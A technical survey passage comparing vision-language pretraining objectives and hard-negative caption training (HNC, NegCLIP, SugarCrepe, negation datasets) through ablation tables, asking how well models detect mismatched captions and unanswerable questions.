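The models compared so far differ in data, size and design as well as in their objectives. To isolate the effect of one objective, researchers have to pretrain the same model several times and change only the losses. Hendricks and colleagues did this in 2021 with a joint transformer that closely resembles ViLBERT, pretrained on about 2.7 million captioned web photographs.

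### Image retrieval with different losses

They tested each version on image retrieval. The model scores a caption against all 1,000 photographs in the Flickr30k test set, and recall at 1 is the percentage of captions for which the right photograph ranks first. Random guessing would score 0.1%. The test is zero-shot, meaning the model gets no training on Flickr30k. A second test uses 5,000 COCO photographs, which makes it harder.

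| Losses in pretraining | Recall at 1, Flickr30k | Recall at 1, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| MRM and ITM | 20.2 | 9.7 |
| MLM and ITM | 41.1 | 22.4 |
| MLM, MRM and ITM | 41.9 | 21.3 |

Without MLM, recall falls by more than half. This is surprising because the ranking comes from the matching head, not from the output that predicts words. A likely reason is that ITM on random negatives rewards the model for finding any discrepancy, while predicting a masked "dog" can require it to find the dog in the image. The matching head can then use what the shared layers learned from predicting masked words. Hendricks and colleagues did not test this explanation.

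The model didn't need MRM. Without it, the model did slightly worse on Flickr30k and slightly better on COCO. But this result required lowering the learning rate from 0.00176 to 0.001 and changing how it decayed, while the full model performed about equally well with either setting. Removing MRM without changing these settings would probably have made it seem necessary.

This comparison doesn't show the effect of ITM, because all three versions have it. The test could hardly include a version without ITM, since that model's matching head would be untrained and give no useful score for ranking photographs. Measuring the effect of removing ITM requires a test that works without that head, such as question answering after fine-tuning. Hendricks and colleagues did fine-tune models on VQA, but only to compare pretraining datasets.

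They also tried a contrastive version of ITM, in which the model has to score the true pair above several mismatched ones. For a model with one layer of cross-modal attention, recall on Flickr30k fell from 37.3 to 35.7, and on COCO it stayed at 19.1. For a model whose image and text streams never attend to each other, recall rose from 15.0 to 17.9 with 32 mismatched pairs and to 19.7 with 1,024. The model with cross-modal attention ran out of memory beyond 32 pairs, so it is unclear whether a larger set would have helped it. The mismatched pairs were also still chosen at random, so the new loss did little more than the old one to make the model check individual words.

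### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Four papers report accuracy on VQA 2.0 for different combinations of objectives: the UNITER paper by Chen and colleagues, *ViLT* (2021), *Align before Fuse* (2021), and *An Empirical Study of Training End-to-End Vision-and-Language Transformers* (2021). *Align before Fuse* introduces ALBEF, and *An Empirical Study* introduces METER, which joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained text encoder.

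| Objectives in vision-language pretraining | UNITER | METER | ALBEF | ViLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but text-pretrained weights | 69.39 | 69.56 | | |
| MRM | 69.02 | | | |
| ITM | 70.04 | 72.63 | | |
| MLM | 71.29 | 74.19 | | |
| MLM and ITM | 71.55 | 74.98 | 71.40 | 70.33 |
| MLM, ITM and masked regions or patches | 71.92 | 74.01, 74.21 | | 70.21 |
| MLM, ITM and contrastive | | | 73.29 | |

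Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the models use different encoders and data. METER's first figure comes from a separate experiment with the same two encoders.

Adding image-text matching (ITM) to masked language modeling (MLM) raised accuracy on ordinary question answering by 0.26 points for UNITER and 0.79 for METER. Adding MLM to ITM raised it by 1.51 and 2.35 points, three to six times as much. ViLT reports nearly the same accuracy across three fine-tuning runs, but this does not measure variation between pretraining runs, so UNITER's 0.26-point gain could be chance.

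ITM might matter more where the model has to judge whether a text is true. In NLVR2, the model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence describes them correctly, so guessing gets about half right. *VisualBERT* (2019) reports an experiment that removed the model's form of ITM and concludes that the objective had a "positive but less significant effect" on this task than other components. For UNITER, Chen and colleagues report 50.86% with text-pretrained weights alone, 52.16% with MRM, 74.08% with ITM, 74.79% with MLM, and 75.98% with ITM and MLM together.

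So MLM prepared the model to judge true and false sentences at least as well as ITM did, even though UNITER's training examples for MLM are all true pairs. Both versions were then fine-tuned on sentences labelled true or false. It seems that either objective can teach a model to relate words to images, and that the labelled examples teach it to use this to judge whether a sentence is true. Fine-tuning on VQA provides hardly any labelled examples of questions that do not fit the image.

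The image-masking results are mixed. UNITER gained 0.37 points from predicting the detector's features and classes for hidden regions. ViLT and METER have no detector, so they used other targets. ViLT lost 0.12 points when it predicted the average colour of a hidden patch. METER lost 0.97 points when it picked the original patch from those in the batch, and 0.77 when it predicted a code for the patch. The METER paper suggests that the objectives may conflict or that many patches may be uninformative.

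Hendricks and colleagues replaced ITM with a contrastive loss, whereas ALBEF keeps ITM and applies an additional contrastive loss to its separate encoders before joining their outputs. ALBEF's 1.89-point gain from the added loss therefore does not contradict their result.

### Regions predicted without the text

MRM could in principle teach a model to compare a text with an image, since the caption often names what a hidden region contains. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) tested whether five architectures, including UNITER, LXMERT and ViLBERT, use the caption this way. All five were pretrained on the same captions with MLM, MRM and ITM. The researchers hid a phrase that names a visible object and measured how much worse the models predicted the phrase without the image. Then they hid the object's region and measured how much worse the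 models predicted the region without the text.

Removing the image raised the loss on hidden words by up to 25%. Removing all the text raised the loss on hidden regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing just the phrase for the object raised it by 0.5% to 3%. The models inferred a hidden region almost entirely from the rest of the image. ViLBERT relied on the text most and LXMERT least.

The detector's labels may explain this. Where Frank and colleagues could compare the detector's first choice with the noun in a human caption, the two agreed only 38% of the time. A model trained on such labels learns that the caption is a poor guide to them, and a further test confirmed that it ignores the caption even where the label is right. Changing the form of the loss, the starting weights or the handling of overlapping regions did not make the models use the text more.

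This fits the small effect of removing MRM, and it makes it less likely that MRM helps models detect false premises. If a question mentions a horse on a sofa but the image contains no horse, a model has to compare the word "horse" with the image regions to detect the error, and MRM apparently gave these models little practice in that.

The results for hidden words are more encouraging, but they partly reflect the models' use of the general scene. Removing only the region that showed the named object hurt predictions much less than removing the whole image. A kitchen, for example, makes "fork" more likely whether or not there is a fork. Removing the object had a larger effect when Frank and colleagues also removed regions that overlapped it slightly, so some of the apparent scene information came from leftover views of the object.

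### Words predicted without the image

MLM rewards the right word regardless of how the model arrives at it. Let $H(w_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{w}})$ be the lowest average loss that any model could reach on a hidden word $w_i$ from the visible text $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ alone, and $H(w_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{w}}, \mathbf{v})$ the lowest it could reach with the image $\mathbf{v}$ as well. The most that the image can contribute is the difference,

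$$I(w_i; \mathbf{v} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{w}}) = H(w_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{w}}) - H(w_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{w}}, \mathbf{v}),$$

known as the conditional mutual information. For words that grammar alone determines, it is close to zero.

In *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language*, Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) found that when ordinary masking is applied to LXMERT's pretraining data, 45% to 50% of the masked tokens are punctuation or stop words (common words like "the" and "of"). In 36% of the sentences, no token is masked, because the sentences are short. If each token has a 15% chance of being masked, a seven-token sentence has no masked tokens with probability $0.85^7 \approx 0.32$.

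They then gave the published LXMERT about 214,000 validation sentences with and without the images. The table shows how often the right word was among the model's top five predictions.

| Hidden tokens | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 89% | 78% |
| Stop words and punctuation only | 98% | 96% |
| Content words only | 76% | 56% |

Some words are hard to predict without the picture. When the hidden word was "motorcycle" in "A person performs a stunt jump on a motorcycle", the loss was 0.25 with the image and 3.96 without it, and the guesses without it were "building", "wall", "beach", "field" and "street". But even for content words, the model ranked the right word in its top five from the text alone more than half the time. This may understate how well text alone can predict the words, because LXMERT had always trained with images. Frank and colleagues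 found that, without the image, similar models predict words worse than a text-only BERT trained on the same captions.

Models can also often guess a hidden verb without seeing the image. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) reports that multimodal transformers had the hidden verb among their top five guesses about 74% of the time, and takes this as a sign that they understand verbs better than matching tests had suggested. But two of its results are still 62.9% and 59.6% when the whole image is hidden.

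A model can sometimes guess a masked piece of a word from the rest of the word, without using the image. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "giraffe" into "gi", "raf" and "fe", and the first and last pieces are enough to predict the middle one. ViLT's pretraining therefore masks whole words. This added only 0.17 points on VQA 2.0 but raised zero-shot image retrieval on Flickr30k from 47.6 to 51.3. Making the hidden word harder to guess from the text evidently improved matching.

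This kind of training could plausibly lead to bad answers. Completing "The man is playing" and answering "What is the man playing?" both favour words that often occur with "man" and "playing", so a model that has learned "tennis" as a completion may more readily fall back on it as an answer. VQA-CP penalises this shortcut. The same shortcut also produces answers to questions with false premises, because those questions still contain the words that suggest an answer.

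LXMERT's pretraining included questions, which can ask about objects that aren't in the picture. Bitton and colleagues give the example "Is there a tiger in the image?" for a picture without a tiger. If "tiger" is masked, nothing in the picture favours that word over the name of any other absent object. The model can lower its loss only by assigning a higher probability to the name of something absent.

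Bitton and colleagues also show wrong answers from LXMERT on GQA and VQA. They observe that the model tends to give common answers or answers correlated with the question, and that the answer is often not in the image. These are selected examples from a fine-tuned model, so MLM may not be the cause. UpDn, which has no masked pretraining, lost 24 points when the common answers changed in VQA-CP. Guessing from text therefore doesn't require MLM, and no experiment here measures how much MLM adds to it.

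### Hiding words that need the image

If ordinary masking teaches a model to guess too much, hiding different words should help. Bitton and colleagues repeated LXMERT's pretraining with several masking rules, using seven passes through the data instead of the original 20. One rule hides exactly one word per sentence and picks a content word 80% of the time. Another hides one word that names an object.

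| Masking rule | GQA, 10% of data | GQA, all data | VQA 2.0, 10% of data | VQA 2.0, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.39 | 58.87 | 65.05 | 68.79 |
| One word, usually a content word | 55.46 | 59.36 | 65.53 | 68.94 |
| One object word | 55.25 | 59.02 | 65.77 | 68.94 |

Without any pretraining, LXMERT scored 53.24 on GQA and 65.10 on VQA 2.0, so ordinary pretraining on a tenth of the data did not improve VQA accuracy. The new masking rules helped most when data were scarce. With all the data, the gain from masking content words shrank from 1.07 to 0.49 points on GQA and from 0.48 to 0.15 on VQA 2.0.

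Part of the gain is unrelated to the image. Hiding one random word per sentence gave 55.07 on GQA, apparently with a tenth of the data. Most of the improvement on GQA came from no longer leaving a third of the sentences unused, and choosing a content word added about 0.4 points. The choice of word mattered more on VQA 2.0, where hiding one random word gave only 65.26.

The change was larger in a different test. Bitton and colleagues gave the models a photograph and the text "A photo of a" with the next word hidden, then checked the top five guesses against the objects in the picture. For a photograph of a motorcycle parade, the published LXMERT guessed "bathroom", "beach", "city", "kitchen" and "woman". The version trained on object words guessed "motorcycle", "bathroom", "parade", "man" and "crowd". Over 2,193 photographs, 10% of the published model's guesses were correct, compared with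 18% for the version trained mainly on content words, even though it had seen half the data for about a third as many passes.

The two versions differ in training length as well as masking, but longer training should have favoured the published model. The choice of masked words seems to have affected how closely the models' guesses followed the image far more than it affected VQA accuracy. It might also have affected how the models handle questions about absent objects, but Bitton and colleagues did not test this.

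### The missing test on unanswerable questions

Later work has changed the pretraining text as well as the losses. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Pre-Training with Jointly Learned Questioner and Dense Captioner*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a model to write questions and answers for about three million web photographs. A model pretrained on these alone scored 73.88% on VQA 2.0, while one pretrained with four caption objectives, including ITM and MLM, scored 72.30%. The question-writing model had been trained on human-written questions and on questions from GQA, so some of the advantage may come from that supervision. Liu and colleagues also discarded every question on which a second model gave a different answer. This made the answers more reliable but probably removed many unanswerable questions.

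For current models, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports accuracy on a benchmark of how well a model understands combinations of words and visual details. The original model scored 48.5%, and fine-tuning on the answers alone raised this to 51.3%. Adding a contrastive loss gave 51.8%, adding a ranking loss 52.7%, and adding both 51.5%, but these differences are too small to attribute to the losses. Fine-tuning improved the model's guesses from text alone by about six points, from 39.2% to between 45.2% and 45.6%, but its answers with the image by only three or four.

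No published ablation of ITM or MLM appears to measure whether a model rejects unanswerable questions. All the experiments above measure retrieval, ordinary accuracy or the prediction of hidden inputs. Vardi and colleagues measured the detection of unanswerable questions in an ablation, but they removed an added image-question signal rather than a pretraining objective.

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) comes closest to testing what each objective contributes. It tests whether matching scores distinguish a photograph that fits a sentence from one with a different subject, verb or object. The model trained without masked region modeling had the best accuracy, 69.5%, although it was about equal to the version trained with it at retrieval. Models with equal retrieval scores can therefore differ in their sensitivity to details, so a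 retrieval test cannot replace a test of rejection. Because this test uses captions and depends on the matching head, it does not show what happens when image-text matching is removed or whether the results extend to questions.

The missing experiment would pretrain one architecture in four versions: with MLM alone, with ITM alone, with both on captions, and with both on captions and questions. The last version would include mismatched questions, as LXMERT's pretraining did. Each version that uses MLM should get the same number of MLM updates. UNITER draws one objective per batch, so adding ITM without extending training would also mean fewer MLM updates.

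All four versions would then get the same fine-tuning on answerable GQA questions and be tested on RGQA. The main metric should be $S$, which measures rejection separately from accuracy. If ITM left $S$ unchanged but improved the Mahalanobis score, which uses the internal features, the model would have learned something about mismatches that its answers do not reflect. Testing the matching heads on the same questions before fine-tuning would show whether they could already detect mismatches. A second test on VQA-Rephrasings could separate the objectives' effects on reworded questions.

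The compute required is modest. Frank and colleagues pretrained a model of this kind in five days on one graphics card. Three runs of each version, enough for a first estimate of the variation between runs, would take about 60 days on one such card, plus fine-tuning.

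## Matching trained on nearly correct captions

If random negatives leave a model unable to detect one wrong word, harder negatives should help. Some researchers pick the most similar wrong captions from the training data, which takes almost no extra work. Others edit correct captions to make them false, which lets them choose which detail is wrong. Both methods improve some scores, but edited captions can also teach a model to recognise edited text.

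### Similar captions from the same batch

ALBEF, the model that adds a contrastive loss to ITM and MLM, picks its negatives by similarity. Its separate encoders have already compared the images and captions in the batch, so *Align before Fuse* reuses those similarities. For image $i$, the probability of drawing the wrong caption $m$ is

$$P(m \mid i) = \frac{\exp(S_{im}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

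Suppose the photograph shows a cat on a table, and the other captions in the batch are "A cat on a sofa", "A dog on a table" and "Two planes on a runway". Their similarities to the photograph are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.07, ALBEF would draw them with probabilities of 66%, 32% and 2%, while random sampling would give each a third. ALBEF also draws one image for each caption in the same way.

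The change raised accuracy on VQA 2.0 from 73.29 to 73.81 and on NLVR2, the test with sentences about two photographs, from 79.88 to 80.35. Image and text retrieval each improved by about half a point. These gains are consistent but small, perhaps because the wrong captions come from a batch of only 512 pairs. The most similar wrong caption in a batch will often name a different object, and "A cat underneath a table" is unlikely to be among the candidates.

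Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, doubt that choosing similar pairs is enough to teach relations and word order. BLIP also trained on similar pairs, but when given a photograph of a horse eating grass, it assigned a probability of 81% to "the grass is eating the horse" rather than the correct sentence.

### Captions altered from scene graphs

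Hard Negative Captions (HNC) supplies the nearly correct captions that a training batch lacks. Dönmez and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in 2026 but had presented it at the CoNLL conference in December 2023, so the experiments concern models from 2019 to 2022. They started from GQA's scene graphs, which list the objects in each photograph with their positions, attributes and relations. A program fills a template with facts from the graph to make a true caption, then replaces one fact to make a false caption. The twelve templates fall into five groups.

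| Group | True caption | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The bowl is teal. | The bowl is white. |
| Relation | The bowl is to the left of the cat. | The bowl is to the right of the cat. |
| Count | There are two jars. | There are three jars. |
| Existence | There is no table that is plastic. | There is at least one table that is plastic. |
| Combination | There are both a white door and a teal bowl. | There are both a metal door and a teal bowl. |

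Where possible, the replacement comes from the same photograph. A model then has to connect the colour to the bowl to reject "The bowl is white", because something else in the photograph is white and checking for a white object is not enough.

The program also has to keep the false captions plausible. When Dönmez and colleagues allowed any replacement from the scene, they got sentences like "the table is sleeping", and a BERT model given only the text could tell true captions from false ones about 70% of the time. They then allowed only combinations that occur somewhere in GQA and matched the word frequencies of true and false captions, which lowered BERT's accuracy to 57.6% (chance is 50%). Scene graphs are incomplete, so an altered relation may happen to be true, and a further check compares the objects' positions to guard against this.

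The result is 16.4 million captions for 74,942 training photographs. Dönmez and colleagues used these captions to train five models further on ITM, all with the same pretraining data and objectives. They did the same with a version of BLIP already fine-tuned for retrieval. The HNC test has 3,201 human-written captions for 100 other photographs, and the model must accept or reject each caption. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the extra training. The BLIP figures for the two caption tests come from the conference version of Dönmez and colleagues' paper.

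| Model | HNC test | VALSE | GQA questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 48.3 → 66.4 | 48.8 → 53.0 | 55.77 → 55.97 |
| LXMERT | 49.0 → 66.2 | 48.9 → 53.0 | 53.48 → 55.45 |
| UNITER | 47.7 → 67.1 | 48.4 → 53.9 | 55.28 → 56.70 |
| VisualBERT | 48.3 → 67.9 | 48.4 → 54.4 | 53.51 → 56.85 |
| VL-BERT | 48.1 → 67.3 | 48.5 → 53.5 | 55.62 → 55.96 |
| BLIP | 53.5 → 69.0 | 57.16 → 57.13 | 57.38 → 57.73 |

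### What the HNC training taught

Before the extra training, the five older models rejected too many correct captions. Correcting this tendency could raise accuracy without teaching the models anything about details, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. Training on the 197,000 captions in *FOIL it!*, the dataset of captions with one wrong object name, should also correct the tendency, but it brought the models to only about 51% on the HNC test. Training on the same number of HNC captions brought them to between 54.1% and 58.6%.

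The models mostly learned to detect the kinds of error they were trained on. Training on *FOIL it!* raised accuracy on VALSE's object-name test to 77–79% but left most other VALSE tests near 50%. Training on HNC brought the object-name test only to 52–55%, but raised accuracy on existence from about 47% to 59–67%. Accuracy on VALSE's spatial relations stayed at 50–52%, even though several HNC templates alter relations. Many of the relations in HNC are "to the left of" and "to the right of", the most common in GQA, while VALSE uses prepositions such as "on" and "underneath".

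Attributes were easier than relations on the HNC test too. The five older models reached 76% to 78% on simple attributes, 63% to 66% on simple relations, and 57% to 60% when a caption joined two relations with "and". Although BLIP's average on VALSE did not change, its accuracy on small numbers rose from 53.3% to 63.1% and its accuracy on object names fell from 72.1% to 59.2%.

Some of the improvement does not depend on the photographs. When Dönmez and colleagues replaced the image features with zeros, the HNC-trained models still averaged up to 55.1%. On object counts, VisualBERT scored 66% with the image and 64% without it. A living room usually has one sofa, so a model can rate a caption with four sofas as unlikely from the text alone. The image clearly mattered for attributes, where VisualBERT scored 77.7% with it and 54.5% without it.

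After fine-tuning on GQA, which consists of ordinary questions, the gains shrank to between 0.2 and 3.3 points. They were statistically significant only for LXMERT, UNITER and VisualBERT, and each figure comes from a single training run. Dönmez and colleagues describe HNC as a "comparable or better initialization" for fine-tuning, which fits these results. However, HNC captions come from the same scene graphs as GQA's questions, so the extra training also gave the models millions of sentences about GQA's objects and attributes. Dönmez and colleagues don't report a control model trained on the same true captions with random negatives, which would show how much of the gain came from the hard negatives.

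Another of their tests pairs statements of everyday knowledge with loosely related pictures from a search. After HNC training, UNITER improved from 58.5% to 62.3%, while ViLBERT fell from 54.0% to 50.9%. Dönmez and colleagues suggest that the models that improved had learned to notice when a picture did not fit and to rely on the text instead. This helps when the text alone determines the answer, but it would lead a model to guess from the wording when a question is unanswerable.

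### NegCLIP and the order of words

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found a similar weakness in CLIP and traced it to the contrastive loss. They shuffled the words of every caption in the COCO retrieval test and measured how often the right photograph still ranked first among 5,000. BLIP's rate fell from 63.5% to 50.5% and CLIP's from 30.1% to 20.5%. The researchers call these losses marginal, although CLIP lost about a third of its correct results. Both models still found many photographs from scrambled text, so a model can do well at retrieval while treating a caption largely as a "bag of words", ignoring word order. Contrastive pretraining also trains models to match images with captions, so it does little to teach them word order.

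Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds two kinds of hard negative to CLIP's training. A program swaps nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases within each caption, turning "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" into a sentence where the zebra eats and the horse drinks. Each batch also includes, for every image, one of its three most similar images in the dataset, along with that image's captions. Let $S^-_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and the altered version of caption $j$. The loss becomes

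$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(S_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(S^-_{ij}/\tau)\big)} + \log\frac{\exp(S_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S_{ji}/\tau)}\right].$$

The altered captions appear only in the first fraction, where the model picks a caption for each image. They are not in the second, where the model picks an image for each caption, because no image matches them.

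Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with this loss and tested it on their own benchmark, ARO, which has more than 50,000 cases. In each case, the model either chooses between a correct sentence and one with swapped objects or attributes, or picks the original caption from five orderings of its words.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 63 | 81 |
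| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 91 |

NegCLIP kept most of CLIP's accuracy at classifying and retrieving images. But its 81% on relations is an average that weights each relation equally, regardless of how many test cases it has. A breakdown by relation gives slightly different averages from those above, 59% for CLIP and 80% for NegCLIP. In that breakdown, CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without the hard negatives averages 64%.

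| Relation | Test cases | CLIP | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| To the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| On | 1,684 | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| Wearing | 949 | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| In | 708 | 63 | 63 | 89 |
| Behind | 574 | 56 | 34 | 29 |

Left and right make up 65% of the 23,937 cases, and NegCLIP is at chance on both, so its overall accuracy could not exceed about 68% even if it got every other case right. The relations it does well on are ones where swapping the objects gives an absurd sentence, as with "the man is wearing the shirt", whereas "the dog is to the left of the tree" is as plausible as its reverse. NegCLIP does worse than chance on "behind", where the reverse is often plausible too.

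### The objection from unnatural text

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, argue that models can score well on tests like ARO by recognising odd sentences. They gave ten existing test tasks to two models that never see the image, one that estimates whether a statement is plausible and one that checks its grammar. On nine of the tasks, at least one of these two beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

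If the training negatives have the same flaws, a model can lower its loss by learning to recognise edited text. It would then score well on the tests and still accept a false caption that is fluent and plausible. This matters for questions with false premises because they can sound natural, as in "What colour is the horse on the sofa?"

Hsieh and colleagues built a cleaner benchmark, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 examples from COCO. ChatGPT wrote the false captions under instructions to keep them fluent and sensible, and people removed any that happened to be true. The researchers then selected examples so that the plausibility and grammar scores favoured the false caption as often as the true one. Both text-only models score about 50% on SugarCrepe.

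They also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without hard negatives and compared the two models on SugarCrepe and on captions made with the older rules. The baseline in the table is the model fine-tuned without hard negatives, so that the effect of the negatives can be separated from the effect of more training on COCO. Chance is 50%.

| Test | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | Published NegCLIP | NegCLIP trained on this kind of change | People |
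|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced, older rules | 77.1 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| One word or phrase replaced, SugarCrepe | 84.8 | 85.4 | 88.3 | 98.7 |
| Two parts swapped, older rules | 68.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Two parts swapped, SugarCrepe | 70.8 | 75.3 | 76.2 | 99.5 |

The published NegCLIP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning drops from 25.5 points on the older swaps to 4.5 on SugarCrepe's, and from 8.7 points to 0.6 on replacements. These drops are not due to a lack of room for improvement, because training on the same kind of change closed only 19% of the gap to human accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 82% on the older ones. For replacements, it closed 25% of the gap on SugarCrepe, compared with 96% on the older ones.

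Training on captions with an added "no" or "not" gives an even clearer example of a shortcut. It raised accuracy on similar test captions from 61.2% to 99.5% but hardly changed accuracy on SugarCrepe's replacements and swaps. If only the false captions contain an added "not", a model can identify them by that word alone.

The drop may also have occurred because SugarCrepe's false captions come from a different source than the training negatives. A model could have learned something real about word order that does not carry over to ChatGPT's edits. Some gain did carry over when Hsieh and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP from scratch on COCO. Swapped negatives raised its score on SugarCrepe's swaps from 60.3% to 68.4%, compared with a 32-point rise on the older swaps.

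HNC partly answers this objection, because Dönmez and colleagues measured how much the text alone revealed about whether a caption was correct, and reduced it. Judging by their models' scores without images, wording does not explain most of the gain on attributes. They did not test the models on SugarCrepe, where the remaining clues in the text would no longer help.

### Retraining on negated captions

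A test of negation needs both true and false captions containing "not", so that a model can't judge a caption by that word alone. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for CLIP-type models. In the multiple-choice part, the model chooses among four captions. Some captions affirm an object ("This image includes A"), some deny one ("This image does not include B"), and others do both. A language model reworded these templates for variety.

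The original CLIP chose the correct caption for 39.2% of the COCO images and NegCLIP for 28.6%, compared with 25% by chance. Training on captions with swapped words had not taught NegCLIP negation. On photographs from another dataset, CLIP scored 82% when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. Its vectors for captions with and without "no" largely overlapped, so the rest of the system would receive nearly the same input for "a dog" and "no dog". Larger models did no better.

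For the retraining data, Alhamoud and colleagues started from about 10 million image-text pairs. A language model proposed plausible objects that were missing from each scene, an object detector checked that they were absent, and the language model wrote new captions mentioning their absence. This gave about 30 million captions for contrastive training. They also made about 40 million captions in sets of four, one true and three false, and used a loss that rewards the model for picking the true one. The retrieval figures below are the percentage of searches with a negated description that returned the right image in the top five.

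| Further training | CLIP, four captions | NegCLIP, four captions | CLIP, retrieval | NegCLIP, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 28.6 | 48.0 | 64.4 |
| Original captions | 34.7 | 28.9 | 54.5 | 66.0 |
| Captions with negation | 47.3 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| Captions with negation and sets of four | 54.4 | 56.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 |

More training on the original captions accounts for 6.5 of the 9.8 points that CLIP gained on retrieval with negated captions. It did not help CLIP choose among four captions, but training on negated captions did. Training on sets of four captions improved that choice further but lowered CLIP's retrieval score, so the two objectives partly compete.

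Even the best model chose a wrong caption for 44% of the images. The training and test captions also come from similar templates and the same language model, so some of the improvement may come from learning their style. Still, the same encoders improved once the training data contained varied denials, which shows that a lack of such examples was a large part of the problem.

### Negatives that make a model worse

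Harder negatives can also hurt a model if they are partly correct. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (October 2026) created negatives by altering the vectors inside CLIP instead of the captions. Some of their recipes mixed the image's own vector into a wrong caption's vector. With all six recipes, CLIP's accuracy at classifying images without task-specific training fell from 10.4% to 7.6%. Mixing in the correct caption's vector instead of the image's raised this only to 8.7%, because the loss then pushed the image away from a vector that partly described it.

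These figures come from small models tested on image classification, so they are weak evidence about wrong details in sentences. But an edited caption that is still true carries a similar risk, which is why HNC checks positions and Hsieh and colleagues had people inspect SugarCrepe's captions.

### From altered captions to altered questions

None of these experiments tests whether a model rejects an unanswerable question. ALBEF's VQA score and HNC's GQA score measure answers to ordinary questions, and the multiple-choice negation test compares captions. The RGQA results showed that a model can be better at answering questions without being better at rejecting unanswerable ones.

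The same architectures detected more wrong attributes in captions after training on nearly correct ones, so random negatives were partly why the models had missed such errors. The improvement is uneven and depends on which errors the negatives contain. A model trained this way might be more likely to notice when a caption calls a brown dog white than when it says a dog on the sofa is under it.

An accuracy of about 67% on the HNC test would also be too low for a useful filter. If errors were equally common for good and bad questions, the filter would reject about a third of the good ones and accept about a third of the bad ones. Accuracy on questions could be even lower, since the head was trained on captions.

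A direct test would need little new material, because RGQA's hard edited questions contain much the same kinds of error as HNC's captions. Researchers could test the matching head on these questions before and after HNC training, both as written and with their assumptions turned into statements. For example, "On which side is the wood mirror?" would become "The mirror is wood." If HNC training improved the head's results only on the statements, the head would have learned to detect a wrong detail in a statement but not in a question.

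Ordinary fine-tuning discards the matching head, so developers would still have to keep it as a separate check or add mismatched questions to the fine-tuning data.

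## Mismatched questions added during fine-tuning

In the 2023 paper that introduced RGQA, Zhang and colleagues also added mismatched questions to the fine-tuning data. They paired photographs with questions written for other photographs, the same way ITM creates mismatched captions. This needs no annotators and helps decide between two explanations for the models' failure on RGQA. Random mismatches may be too crude to teach a model to reject questions, or they may work but have trained only the matching head during pretraining, which fine-tuning discards.

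### A target of zero for every answer

A mismatched question has no right answer, so its target is zero for every answer on the list. The loss for one such question becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mismatch}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{A}\log(1-p_k).$$

Each term has the same form as the ITM loss for a mismatched pair, $-\log(1-s)$, so each answer's output is trained much like a small matching head. Suppose a photograph contains no dog and the model is asked what colour the dog is. If it gives "brown" a probability of 0.8 and "black" 0.1, these two answers add about 1.71 to the loss, and training pushes both probabilities down. At test time, the model rejects a question if no answer passes the threshold, as in the comparison of nine models.

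With LXMERT, Zhang and colleagues also tried rejecting questions through a separate output, a separate network, or an extra "unanswerable" answer option. The ordinary answer head with zero targets had the best average AUAF, which combines correct answers with rejection.

Random pairing sometimes produces a question that fits the photograph. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 pairs and found 77 unanswerable. The other 23 also get zeros as targets, so training penalises right answers to them. For example, "Is this indoors or outdoors?" can be answered for almost any photograph. If there is one random pair for every original pair, half the training examples with this question have the right answer as the target and half have zeros, and the image does not indicate which. An output of 0.5 for the right answer then minimises the loss, however obvious that answer is. Confidence after this training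 therefore depends partly on how specific a question is.

### Large gains on coarse mismatches

The table gives AUAF averaged over RGQA's four subsets, in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | BUTD | UNITER | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions only | 36.50 | 39.01 | 42.60 |
| With random mismatches | 47.02 | 50.35 | 52.65 |
| With random mismatches and RoI Mixup | 47.60 | 51.05 | 53.27 |
| Ensemble of the two models above | 48.28 | 51.80 | 53.52 |
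| With similar mismatches only | 40.20 | 42.96 | 48.72 |

Fine-tuning with randomly mismatched questions raised scores by 10 to 11.4 points. BUTD, which has no vision-language pretraining, gained 10.5 points, about as much as the two pretrained models, so a model does not need image-text matching (ITM) to benefit from this training.

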